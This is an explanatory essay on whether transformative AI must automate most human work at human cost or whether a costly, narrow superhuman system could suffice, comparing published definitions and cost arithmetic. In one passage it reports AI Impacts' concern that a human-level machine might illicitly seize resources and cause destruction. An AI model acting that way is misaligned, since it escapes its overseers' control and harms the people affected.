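# Does transformative AI have to replace most human work, or could a few costly superhuman abilities be enough?

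## What the disagreement is about

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky defined the term this way in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), while he led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Forecasters have since argued about when such AI will arrive, and they disagree about dates partly because they disagree about what the AI would have to be able to do, and at what cost. Some think it must be able to do most paid human work for no more than human workers cost. Others think a system could bring about the transition by far outperforming people at a few decisive tasks, even if every hour of its work were very expensive and it were useless in most jobs.

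### The broad view and the narrow view

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use the strictest version of the broad view in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. The contest was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning something like AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They set human cost, the cost of paying a person for the same work, at $25 an hour. They point out that this bar is higher than "the unambiguous attainment of expensive superhuman AGI or cheap but uneven AGI". A machine that outperformed people at everything would not qualify if it cost too much to run, and neither would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities.

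That follows from how the contest framed its question, and it does not show that nothing less could transform the world. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett come closer to arguing for that in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that automating labour across the board should add far more to output than automating research, because employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. They also expect broad automation to come first, because research jobs require so many different abilities that an AI able to do the whole of one could already do most other jobs. Yet they concede that a technology that automated all research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. On the figures they use, American labour productivity has grown by about 1.9 per cent a year since 1988.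 An extra few points would be a very large change, though whether it would amount to a new industrial revolution depends partly on how that is defined.

Karnofsky wanted a more inclusive term, one that could cover AI that lacks many human abilities but is still transformative because "its impact comes from a relatively small number of domains". His examples include AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and AI that brings a leap in surveillance, though he said the latter would count only if events played out in certain ways. He required a price near human cost only where AI transforms the economy by doing people's jobs, so an AI that invents a decisive technology could cost more. This view reflects his judgment that new technologies and ideas largely drove both the agricultural and the industrial revolution, and that a machine that produces such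 ideas might therefore drive another.

Suppose a hypothetical AI, the example system, costs $5,000 per hour of work, surpasses every human researcher at theory, design and programming, and cannot do most other jobs. Running one copy for 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year, would cost $10 million. The example system does not meet the contest's definition, because it cannot do most jobs and costs 200 times the $25 ceiling. It may meet Karnofsky's, depending on what its work leads to.

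A forecaster therefore has to choose a definition before giving a date. Two people could agree on every technical fact, including the year in which a laboratory first runs the example system, and still give dates for transformative AI that are decades apart. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of their version by 2043 below 1 per cent, even though their deadline was later. They surely disagree about the technology as well, and it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the definitions. But anyone who compares the two figures without noticing that the questions differ will mistake the whole gap for a disagreement about AI.

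### Tasks, jobs and costs

A job is a bundle of tasks. A machine can automate several of them, meaning do them in place of a person, without being able to do the whole job. Erdil and Barnett illustrate this with medical scientists. They took 14 tasks from O*NET, a survey of American occupations, and judged which of them an AI could do by abstract reasoning alone, meaning with words, logic and mathematics. They judged that it could do six, including writing articles and applying for grants, but only one of the five most important. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Some of their judgments are open to dispute. For example, they decided that abstract reasoning wasn't enough to "plan and direct studies", though much of that task looks like reasoning. But changing a few judgments wouldn't alter the general point, because even if an AI wrote perfect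 papers, a person would still have to do the laboratory work.

Broad automation means AI doing most of the tasks that people now do for pay, for no more than people cost. A narrow superhuman system is far better than the best people at a few kinds of task but cannot do most others.

People may also not use AI for all the work it can do. In a working paper reported on by Fortune (2026), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo argues that people may keep most of their present work even after AGI arrives, because much of that work matters too little to growth to be worth automating. If he is right, an economy could be transformed without machines ever taking over most of today's jobs, so counting the jobs they have taken would be a poor test of whether a transformation has happened. His argument gives little support to the narrow view, however, because the AI he has in mind is general.

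Cost also has two parts, the training cost of making a system and the running cost of using it for one more hour or task. Either can change without the other, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Once developers have trained a model, they can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has estimated millions. But developers can also get better answers by letting a trained model compute for longer on each question. If a model uses a hundred times as much computing per answer, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, and the cost of each answer may rise up to a hundredfold. Ord concludes that the first AI able to match people might cost more than people do. Researchers could then have time to study such systems and show them to world leaders before the systems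 transform society.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord later tried to measure how close actual systems had come to this. He divided the cost of having an AI agent do a programming task by the hours a human engineer would need for it. OpenAI's model o3 cost about $40 an hour on the tasks where it was most economical. It cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, which take a person about an hour and a half and which it failed half the time. A human engineer cost about $120 an hour. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high, and those models are now old. Still, the pattern is relevant to the example system. The same model can be far cheaper than a person on short tasks but more expensive at the edge of its abilities, where a narrow superhuman system would work.

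More recent figures on total spending are easy to misread as running costs. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day in October, at list prices. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia said his team's computing costs far exceed the cost of its employees. But researchers often run several agents at once, and a team that works on deep learning may need computing for its own experiments. A large bill can reflect the amount of machine work an organisation buys, so it doesn't show whether an hour of that work costs more than an hour of a person's.

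### Human level at any cost, and at human cost

Confusion about price predates current AI systems. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, observed in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that people used "human-level AI" to mean either a machine that replicates human cognitive behaviour at any cost or one that does so at the price of a human. She wrote that the expensive machine could plausibly come years earlier and should arguably be much less exciting economically, but that people often imagine both arriving together because they lack separate terms for them.

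Grace also observed that an AI's skills develop at different rates, so by the time a system has every human skill, it will be far better than people at many of them. A "human-level" machine built in 2015 would already have been much better than any person at arithmetic. So before there is broad AI, there will very likely be systems that are superhuman at some things and still incapable of others. Someone who holds the broad view can accept all of this. The dispute is over whether the transformation can begin at that stage or has to wait until AI gains the missing skills.

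AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) distinguishes between matching human abilities at any cost and matching them at human cost, and lists the questions for which each matters. The first matters for how people will react to such a machine, and for whether it might seize resources illicitly and cause destruction. The second matters for whether AI will replace people in the labour market and whether the economy will grow very fast. This suggests that neither side can be right about every kind of transformation, because a system too expensive for ordinary jobs could still do damage.

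### Four kinds of system

Breadth and cost are separate questions, so together they give four combinations.

| | At or below human cost | Above human cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | A hypothetical AI that does nearly all valuable tasks for $25 an hour or less | A hypothetical AI that reproduces everything a person can do, for ten billion dollars a year |
| **Narrow** | A phone multiplying four-digit numbers | The example system, at $5,000 an hour |

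Hardly anyone on either side would dispute that the broad, cheap system could transform the world. But superhuman ability alone doesn't show that a machine will be transformative. A person needs about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, and a phone can do some 500 billion such multiplications in that time. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* puts the cost of running the phone for that minute at about a five-thousandth of the person's wage. A high price doesn't prove much either. AI Impacts, the source of the ten-billion-dollar machine example, notes that companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so even a microscope might be "super-human" in this sense. People who hold the narrow view have to explain why a system's few strengths would be decisive when multiplying very fast and seeing very small objects were not.

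The dispute is therefore about the expensive column, especially the box containing the example system. Real systems do not fit neatly into any of the four boxes. Even within AI research, OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the software that runs finished models. Systems also move between boxes as developers lower prices and add abilities, so a costly narrow system might become, or help to build, a cheap broad one.

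### Sufficient by itself, or sufficient as a route

People who say that a costly narrow system would be enough may be making either of two claims, and they often don't distinguish them. The first is that the system would cause the transformation directly, while remaining costly and narrow. For example, it might design a very cheap source of energy, which ordinary firms then build, or a weapon that lets one state dominate the others. The second is that the system would work on AI research and soon produce cheap, broad AI, which would then cause the transformation. OpenAI stated the hope behind this second claim in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), writing that automated AI research "can bring down the cost of advanced intelligence". The company also cautioned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

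The route claim agrees with the broad view that cheap, broad AI does the transforming, and adds only that a costly narrow system would get us there quickly. How much the two views differ in practice depends on how quickly. Suppose a laboratory switches on the example system in 2035. If a cheap, broad successor follows within a year, a forecaster who waits for broad automation and one who watches for the first superhuman researcher will name nearly the same date. If the successor takes 20 years, the example system was only an early step. Erdil and Barnett doubt that the successor would come quickly, arguing that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as clever researchers. AI Impacts, too, counts a legitimate runaway in AI development among the things that need AI at human cost. That requirement seems too strict, since laboratories may well pay far more than ordinary wages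 for better AI research. In October, a tenth of OpenAI's researchers used agents worth about $23,000 or more a day.

The claim that the system is sufficient by itself doesn't depend on any successor, so it could be true even if AI research stalled the day after the example system appeared. But anyone who makes the claim has to explain how a proof, a design or a weapon produced by the system would change the world while people still do nearly everything else. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research does little to explain this.

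### How to judge a claim

A reader who meets the claim that some costly, narrow AI would be transformative can take it in this order.

1. Settle what the speaker means by transformative AI. A definition by effect leaves open which systems could cause the transition, whereas a definition by ability and price rules out the example system before anyone has looked at what it can do.
2. Ask whether the system is supposed to cause the transformation itself or to lead to the AI that does. If it is a route, ask how long the route takes.
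3. Compare the running cost with what the output is worth. A wage is the right yardstick when a system takes over routine work hour after hour. It is the wrong one for a one-off output, such as a proof or a design, which someone need produce only once for everyone to use.
4. Look for bottleneck tasks, the ones that output depends on and that AI cannot yet do. If the example system designs a drug in an afternoon, people still have to test it on patients.
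5. Examine the particular ability. Speakers usually have in mind scientific discovery, AI research, or a means of power such as hacking, weapons or persuasion, and a good case for one of these does little for the others.
6. Work out the forecast under both definitions. If the date hardly moves, the choice of definition can be left alone. If it moves by decades, much of what looked like a disagreement about AI was a disagreement about a word.

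## Choosing a definition of transformative AI

The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* (2023), a reference entry on a website for AI safety researchers, defines transformative AI by its effects on the world, unlike AGI and superintelligence, which it defines by what a system can do. Many writers nevertheless define transformative AI by ability, usually the share of human work a system can do.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

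Karnofsky gave two definitions of transformative AI in 2016. The first compares it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought this left a great deal of room for judgment, so he added a more detailed definition, which an AI meets if it fits at least one of three descriptions.

1. The science route: AI that could do everything human scientists have to do, without their help, to develop some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition that large.
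2. The jobs route: AI that could do, without help, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned over half of its wages, for costs "in the same range" as employing people.
3. The AI-technology route: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Only the jobs route includes a condition on cost. For the other two, the practical limit on cost is what a government or firm would pay for the result.

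If the decisive technology is a vaccine or a reactor, the science route requires running experiments, which the example system can't do. The system would fit the detailed description only if the technology required nothing beyond theory, design and programming. Karnofsky's own illustrations require less. One is an AI that designs experiments, with no mention of carrying them out. Another speeds up progress in an important area of science but remains limited elsewhere. Both seem to fit the general comparison better than the detailed description. He allowed for this by writing that neither definition strictly implies the other, although he thought that anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the general one. So the example system could still count as transformative even if it fits none of the three routes.

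The jobs route refers to the tasks of 2016, so the target doesn't move as people leave automated work for new jobs. An AI can qualify on either jobs or wages. Because rich countries pay a large share of the world's wages, it might qualify on wages while it was still unable to do most of the world's jobs. The route depends on what AI could do, so an AI would qualify before most employers had adopted it. The science route also depends on what AI could do, but it requires a further judgment that people can make only afterwards, once they agree on which technology drove the transition.

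### How large the change must be

In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people misunderstood the general definition. They tended to think of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed in business conferences and reports, which usually means something much smaller. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

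It was also much larger than the change that followed the Scientific Revolution. Karnofsky's illustration that a speed-up of science like that of the Scientific Revolution might be enough therefore looks too generous. By Muehlhauser's measures, discoveries would also have to change how people live, on a scale that seventeenth-century discoveries took a long time to reach.

Muehlhauser also distinguished when a transformation becomes more or less inevitable from when most of it happens. He suggested that by 1810 the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed, even though most of it was still to come. AI could likewise "lock in" a transformation while daily life looked much the same. This is a sensible reading of Karnofsky's word "precipitates", but it makes the definition hard to apply at the time, since someone in 1810 could not have proved that the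 industrial revolution's impact was guaranteed.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) propose three levels, which allow smaller changes to count. At every level the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated. AI is "narrowly transformative" if it could cause such a change mainly in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. It is "transformative" if the change could reach most important aspects of life, as electricity did. It is "radically transformative" if the change could also be extreme enough to rival the agricultural or industrial revolution. Only the radical level matches what Karnofsky meant, so people who call AI transformative because they expect it to matter as much as electricity are claiming much less than he was.

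"Narrowly" here refers to how far the effects spread, not to how many abilities the system has. A system with few abilities could have very broad effects if, for example, it designed a source of energy that every industry adopted. Military power is harder to classify. A change must be both broad and extreme to reach the radical level, and a weapon that let one state dominate the others would start as a change in warfare but might end by altering nearly everything. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that surveillance might lead to robust authoritarianism, or autonomous weapons to an unprecedented war between great powers, and that the effects could then be much wider than their scheme suggests.

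### Definitions that count human work

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least 50 per cent of economically useful work. Many narrow systems could together meet this definition, because only the total counts. When they surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, they asked, without using the term, when AI would be able to do 50, 90 or 99 per cent of the tasks people do for pay, at least as well as a typical person. The definition requires AI to replace people, but these questions were only about ability and set no price. A machine that could do every task for $5,000 an hour would therefore pass all three thresholds, even though it would replace hardly anyone. Some respondents, however, may have taken "feasible" to include a price.

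The 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts describes use a much stricter definition. Under it, high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, as with serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Karnofsky had used the same term for a system that can carry out *most* professions at least as well as a typical human, with no condition on price, so a machine could meet his definition years before it met the surveys' one.

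The Open Philanthropy contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered set a slightly lower bar, requiring AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks. Its full definition, in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023), covers strategically as well as economically valuable tasks. It also requires that developers can train the AI for these tasks quickly and affordably, so it limits training costs as well as running costs. The organisers' underlying concern was the existential threat from advanced AI, and they also welcomed essays about related concepts, including transformative AI.

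Some economists use "transformative AI" to mean full automation. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use it for AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help, and so would automate all human labour if adopted. They consider this a somewhat higher bar than AGI, whereas Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be mostly the less restrictive of the two. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls a scenario "non-transformative" if scarce human thinking still limits how much AI can add to the economy, even though AI raises output. By that definition, the example system could not be transformative, whatever it discovered, as long as production elsewhere depended on human thinking.

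In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek start from a scenario rather than a criterion. They had asked economists at a 2025 conference to assume something like Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", which means millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest people in virtually all cognitive domains and work 10 to 100 times as fast. This is a good way to get economists to think about large changes, but the scenario combines breadth, quality, speed and numbers, so a study that assumes all four can't easily show whether fewer would be enough.

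A condition on price can also be easy to miss. Open Philanthropy's summary of a report on how quickly AI might advance refers to AGI that could "readily" perform tasks. A footnote explains that "readily" means, among other things, that organisations would find it profitable to make the changes needed to use AI for the task. A machine that could do an accountant's job for $5,000 an hour wouldn't meet this condition, because organisations would lose money by using it.

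### Growth thresholds

Another approach is to define transformative AI by its effect on economic statistics. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives growth of about 20 to 30 per cent a year. World output now grows at around 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in a little over 20 years, whereas growth of 30 per cent would double it in less than three.

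The industrial revolution would fail this test, because growth in the data Davidson cites did not pass 3 per cent until shortly after 1900. The 30 per cent threshold matches the industrial revolution only in the proportional increase in growth. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent and a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3, and one more tenfold increase would bring it to 30. The threshold makes "comparable to the industrial revolution" precise, but stricter than it needs to be. If AI raised growth to 10 per cent and kept it there for 30 years, the world economy would become about 17 times as large without crossing the threshold.

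*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightens the wording by requiring output to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries. If a war cut world output from 100 to 60 and it rebounded to 90 the next year, output would have grown by 50 per cent that year but would still be below its old peak.

### Grades of ability

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes a scale that grades performance and generality separately, so unlike the definitions based on work, it has a place for systems that excel at only a few tasks. The lowest performance grade, "emerging", is about the level of an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "exceptional" correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "superhuman" means better than everyone. A system can earn each grade either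 for a limited set of tasks or for a wide range of non-physical ones, including learning new skills. The paper's example of a superhuman narrow system is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

The example system belongs in the same box. So does Stockfish, a chess program, because the scale measures how well a system does a task, not how much the task matters. The scale also leaves out cost, so a machine that costs $5 an hour gets the same grade as an equally able one that costs $5,000 an hour. These omissions are reasonable in a scale for AGI, but they mean a high grade doesn't make a system transformative.

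*A Definition of AGI* (2025) reduces ability to a single score, which was 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 57 per cent for GPT-5. This score is useful for tracking general progress, but it would presumably underrate a system with a few decisive strengths, since weaknesses elsewhere would lower the total.

### Four systems under these definitions

Four hypothetical systems show how much the choice of definition matters. The first is the example system, which costs $5,000 an hour. The second is an office assistant that does half of all office work for almost nothing. The third is an all-rounder that does every job better than any person but also costs $5,000 an hour. The fourth is a military system that can only plan and run military operations, but gives the state that owns it a decisive lead over its rivals.

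| Definition | Example system | Office assistant | All-rounder | Military system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Depends on its discoveries | Probably not | Depends on its uses | Depends on what the state does |
| One of the three 2016 routes | Only if the decisive technology needs no laboratory work | No | Yes, if it develops a decisive technology | Yes, if its use drives a transition that large |
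| Replaces people in half of useful work | No | No | No, too expensive | No |
| Three levels of transformation | Any level, depending on its discoveries | Perhaps the middle level | Any level, depending on its uses | Narrow, perhaps higher |
| High-level machine intelligence: every task, better and more cheaply | No | No | No, too expensive | No |
| The contest's AGI: nearly all tasks at human cost | No | No | No, too expensive | No |
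| Full automation, with no price set | No | No | Yes | No |
| Growth above 30 per cent a year | Only if its discoveries raise growth that far | Very unlikely | Only if its discoveries raise growth that far | Very unlikely |
| Grades of performance and generality | Superhuman, narrow | Competent or better, probably narrow | Superintelligence | Superhuman, narrow |

The example system fails every definition based on the amount of work AI does, and it does not unconditionally meet any definition of transformative AI. Whether it meets the remaining definitions depends on how its discoveries affect the world. The all-rounder would earn the top grade on DeepMind's scale and meet Growiec and Prettner's definition, but it would be too expensive to count as high-level machine intelligence. If its price fell to $20 an hour, it would meet that definition too, even with no new abilities.

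A definition based on work or output could exclude the military system. A state could use the system to subdue every rival while employment and growth stayed the same, or while a war made the world poorer. The office assistant, by contrast, would disrupt the working lives of a great many people but would be transformative, if at all, only in the sense that electricity was. Someone can deny that it is transformative and still consider it important.

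### What each kind of definition is good for

A growth threshold is the easiest definition to check, although official statistics miss some benefits, such as free digital services. But by the time world output has grown by 30 per cent in a year, governments will have lost much of their chance to prepare. The threshold also leaves out changes in who holds power, which are a large part of what people fear.

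Definitions by ability can give earlier warning, especially if they are based on what AI could do rather than what firms have adopted. Morris and colleagues recommend this approach partly because laws and social attitudes can delay the use of a capable system for reasons unrelated to its abilities. But nobody can test a machine on every task, and a definition that requires ability at nearly all tasks may give warning too late if a few abilities are enough to do the damage.

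A definition by effect comes closest to what people hope for or fear, but it is the hardest to apply in advance. It is still the best definition for asking whether a narrow system could be enough, because it leaves the answer open. A government can adopt it and also watch for particular abilities, such as superhuman research or hacking, provided it treats them as warning signs rather than the transformation itself. Other definitions suit other purposes. For example, an economist who studies wages after full automation can reasonably assume full automation, as long as readers know that.

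### Swapped definitions and misread conditions

Changing definitions partway through an argument can mislead readers. Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI as full automation, then quote Karnofsky's comparison with past revolutions as though it meant the same thing. They also list expected arrival dates from several sources, including Cotra, who had used the term for AI that drives very fast growth. Their calculations don't depend on treating the definitions as equivalent, but a reader could easily mistake the dates for forecasts of full automation. Stanford's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) makes a smaller change by attributing to Karnofsky the condition that the transition happen "over a much shorter time period" than the earlier revolutions. His 2016 definition has no such condition, and adding it would exclude a system whose discoveries took two centuries to transform the world.

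Switching definitions partway through can make a bad argument look valid. For example, someone might argue that transformative AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, that transformative AI must be able to do every job, and that the example system therefore can't change the world that much. The first premise is true by Karnofsky's general definition, but the two sides dispute the second. The second premise is true by Growiec and Prettner's definition, but the first then becomes a prediction about what full automation would do. Even if that prediction is right, it doesn't rule out other systems having the same effect. Supporters of the narrow view can make a similar mistake by showing that a system would be transformative in the sense that nuclear weapons were, then claiming it would have the consequences of an industrial revolution.

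Karnofsky's detailed definition requires an AI to fit "one or more" of three descriptions, so an AI can qualify without being able to do most paid work at about human cost. Someone who quotes only the jobs description may mistake it for a necessary condition rather than a sufficient one. Karnofsky wrote only that an AI fitting that description would likely be enough for a major economic transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise note that some people may doubt whether even human-level AI could match the industrial revolution by itself.

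Karnofsky's definition allows a system with few abilities to count as transformative, but that doesn't show that any such system will. DeepMind rates AlphaFold as better than the world's top scientists at predicting protein structures, yet that ability alone hasn't led to a new industrial revolution.

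## Comparing what a system costs with what its output is worth

A system that costs $5,000 an hour can change the world only if someone will pay to run it. The most a buyer should pay depends on whether people could do the same work.

### Two purchase tests

When people can do the work, AI is worth buying only if a successful result costs less from the AI than from a person, with checking included in both figures. This is the wage test. Suppose an attempt costs $10 to run and $10 to check, and half of all attempts succeed. A buyer will need two attempts on average, so each good result costs $40. If a person would cost $50, the AI is cheaper. It is still cheaper if it gets only one attempt and a person takes over whenever it fails, because the average cost is then $20 plus half of $50, or $45. In both cases, the AI passes the test if one attempt, including checking, costs less than the person's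 price multiplied by the AI's chance of success.

This assumes that checking catches every failure. If some get through, the buyer also has to count the damage they cause, which might be trivial for an advertisement and enormous for a bridge.

Reliability can matter more than the price of an attempt. In one test case from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of what coding agents spend, an agent had to fix a software bug from the original bug report. It succeeded in 47 per cent of attempts with little time to think and 99 per cent with more. The quick setting therefore saves money only if an attempt costs less than about half as much as one at the slower setting. Sometimes the output isn't good enough to be worth buying at any price. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reports that in November 2026 none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee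 on real tasks from its own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Economists often build the wage test into their models. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Walking over uneven ground needs far more than adding up numbers in a spreadsheet. Two tasks that each take a person an hour may therefore need very different amounts of computing, so AI has no single hourly price. Once a machine can do a task, firms use whichever is cheaper, the machine or the worker. But people can do every task in this model, so it leaves out work that only a machine could do.

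Wages don't limit how much it is worth paying an AI to do work that nobody can do. Under the value test, the AI is worth buying if the value of the result, multiplied by the chance of getting it, exceeds the cost. This test applies to cases such as paying an AI to work on an unsolved mathematics problem. One copy of the example system costs $10 million for a working year. If that year had a 1 per cent chance of producing a design worth $2 billion, it would be worth $20 million on average, so it would pass the test even though 99 buyers out of 100 would get nothing. A small firm might sensibly refuse the gamble, while a government could fund a hundred such attempts. The chance of success is hard to estimate, however, because work that has never succeeded has no track record. If the true chance were 0.1 per cent, the year would be worth only $2 million on average, and buying it would be a mistake.

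Much research falls between the two tests, because people could do it eventually. The system's contribution is the time it saves. If a treatment is worth $1 billion a year, and the system finds it in 2040 when researchers would have found it in 2045, the system has added about $5 billion, not the whole value of the treatment.

### What $50 billion buys

Suppose a government or company has $50 billion to spend in one year. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

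At $5,000 an hour, $50 billion buys 10 million hours of the example system, or about 5,000 person-years at 2,000 hours each. At $25 an hour, it buys 2 billion hours, or a million person-years. These figures assume that the system works at the same speed as a person. If it worked faster, each hour would produce more, and the system might pass the wage test. For example, if it took one hour to do a programming task that took an engineer two months, the system would be cheaper even if the engineer earned only $25 an hour.

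The million person-years are worth more wherever someone has to do the work again for each customer, as in teaching, nursing or bookkeeping. Five thousand brilliant tutors can teach only 5,000 classes at a time. In such work, each year of the expensive system's time would have to achieve as much as 200 years of ordinary work to match the million person-years.

The 5,000 are worth more when the work needs an ability that extra workers can't supply and many people can use the result. World output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so a design that raised it by 0.1 per cent would add more than $100 billion a year for as long as people used it. A million workers who each produced slightly more than the $50,000 they cost would add a little over $50 billion, once. Over ten years, ignoring interest, the design would add more than $1 trillion, so even a one-in-twenty chance of finding it would be worth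 about as much as the million workers' output.

Those odds could be too generous. All 5,000 person-years come from copies of the same system, which may have the same ideas, so the last thousand might add much less than the first. But this budget gives little support to the broad view either. A million workers is less than 1 per cent of the American labour force, too few to be transformative. For cheap AI labour to match the effect of the industrial revolution, buyers would have to spend many times more than $50 billion, or the price would have to fall far below $25.

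### Costs that users can share

A developer can spread a system's training cost across all its users, but every hour of use adds to the running cost. Suppose the example system cost $10 billion to train. If customers bought 10 million hours, the developer would have to add $1,000 to the price of each hour to recover the training cost. If they bought only 1 million hours, it would have to add $10,000, which is twice the running cost. A narrow system is at a disadvantage because fewer people have a use for it. The cost of training the leading language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

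What the system produces can have the same cost structure. If one copy spends 2,000 hours on a design, the design costs $10 million. Shared among ten million households, that is $1 each, so it hardly matters that the machine cost 200 times as much per hour as a person. But a legal opinion that is useful to only one client has to be worth its whole cost to that client.

Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs argue in *Transformative AI and Firms* that AI turns scarce, expensive talent into something with a high fixed cost and little or no cost for each further use. They have in mind AI that surpasses people in most domains and spreads easily. Their argument describes the example system's discoveries, which cost a lot to make and little to use again, but not the system itself, because every hour of running it is expensive.

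They write a firm's output as

Y = A(I) × F(K, L, I)

where K is capital, L is labour, I is machine intelligence and A is productivity, meaning how much the firm gets from everything it uses. Intelligence can raise output in two ways. As one of the inputs in F, it works like any other kind of labour, and a firm will pay $5,000 for another hour only if that hour adds at least $5,000 of output. Through A, it makes all the capital and labour more productive at once. If the formula is applied to a whole economy, a discovery that raises A by 1 per cent raises output by 1 per cent, however large the economy is. The case for broad automation rests mainly on F, while the case for a costly machine scientist rests on A.

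But the buyer may not receive this value. Chatterji (OpenAI's chief economist when the paper appeared) and his co-authors warn that firms could struggle to profit from new ideas once anyone can buy genius. A company might then refuse to pay for a discovery that would benefit the world far more than it cost, because competitors would soon copy it. A government might pay anyway, as governments already do for basic science, so whether a system passes the value test can depend on who is buying.

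### How long a high price lasts

The example system costs 200 times the $25 ceiling. If its price falls by a factor of f every year, the gap closes in ln 200 ÷ ln f years, which is about 3.3 years for a 5-fold yearly fall, 2.3 years for a 10-fold fall and 1.4 years for a 50-fold fall. These figures are also a rough guide to how many years might separate Grace's two kinds of human-level machine. The gap could start out much wider. AI Impacts' imaginary machine, at ten billion dollars a year, costs 200,000 times as much as a person at $25 an hour, so even a 10-fold yearly fall would take more than five years to close the gap.

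A lower price doesn't give a system new abilities. At $25 an hour, the example system still couldn't do most jobs, so it would not amount to broad automation.

Falling prices also give buyers a reason to wait. If a $10 million project will cost $1 million next year, paying for it now makes sense only if having the result a year earlier is worth more than $9 million. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why anyone should adopt an ordinary AI service now if a better and cheaper one is only months away. A state has good reason to buy now if it fears a rival will get a weapon first, but a mathematician with no competitors may have no such reason.

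### Why the measured rates disagree

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall differ widely, mainly because researchers have measured different things. Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. In 2025 Epoch AI used six benchmarks, or standard tests, to measure how quickly the token price of reaching a given score had fallen. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest falls were recent, and Epoch AI cautioned that they might not last. It has since said that these figures aren't ideal evidence, partly because they don't account for reasoning models, which may write far more tokens to reach an answer.

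In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to get the cost of running a whole benchmark. Among models that offered the best score for their price between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on science questions and 12-fold on mathematics. Their estimate for software engineering, the closest of the three to paid work, was also about 5-fold, but they had too little data to be sure that the cost fell at all.

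They also tried to separate the causes, attributing a roughly 3-fold yearly fall in price to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Competition can reduce a seller's profit margin only to zero. If better algorithms alone kept lowering the price, the 200-fold gap would take almost five years to close.

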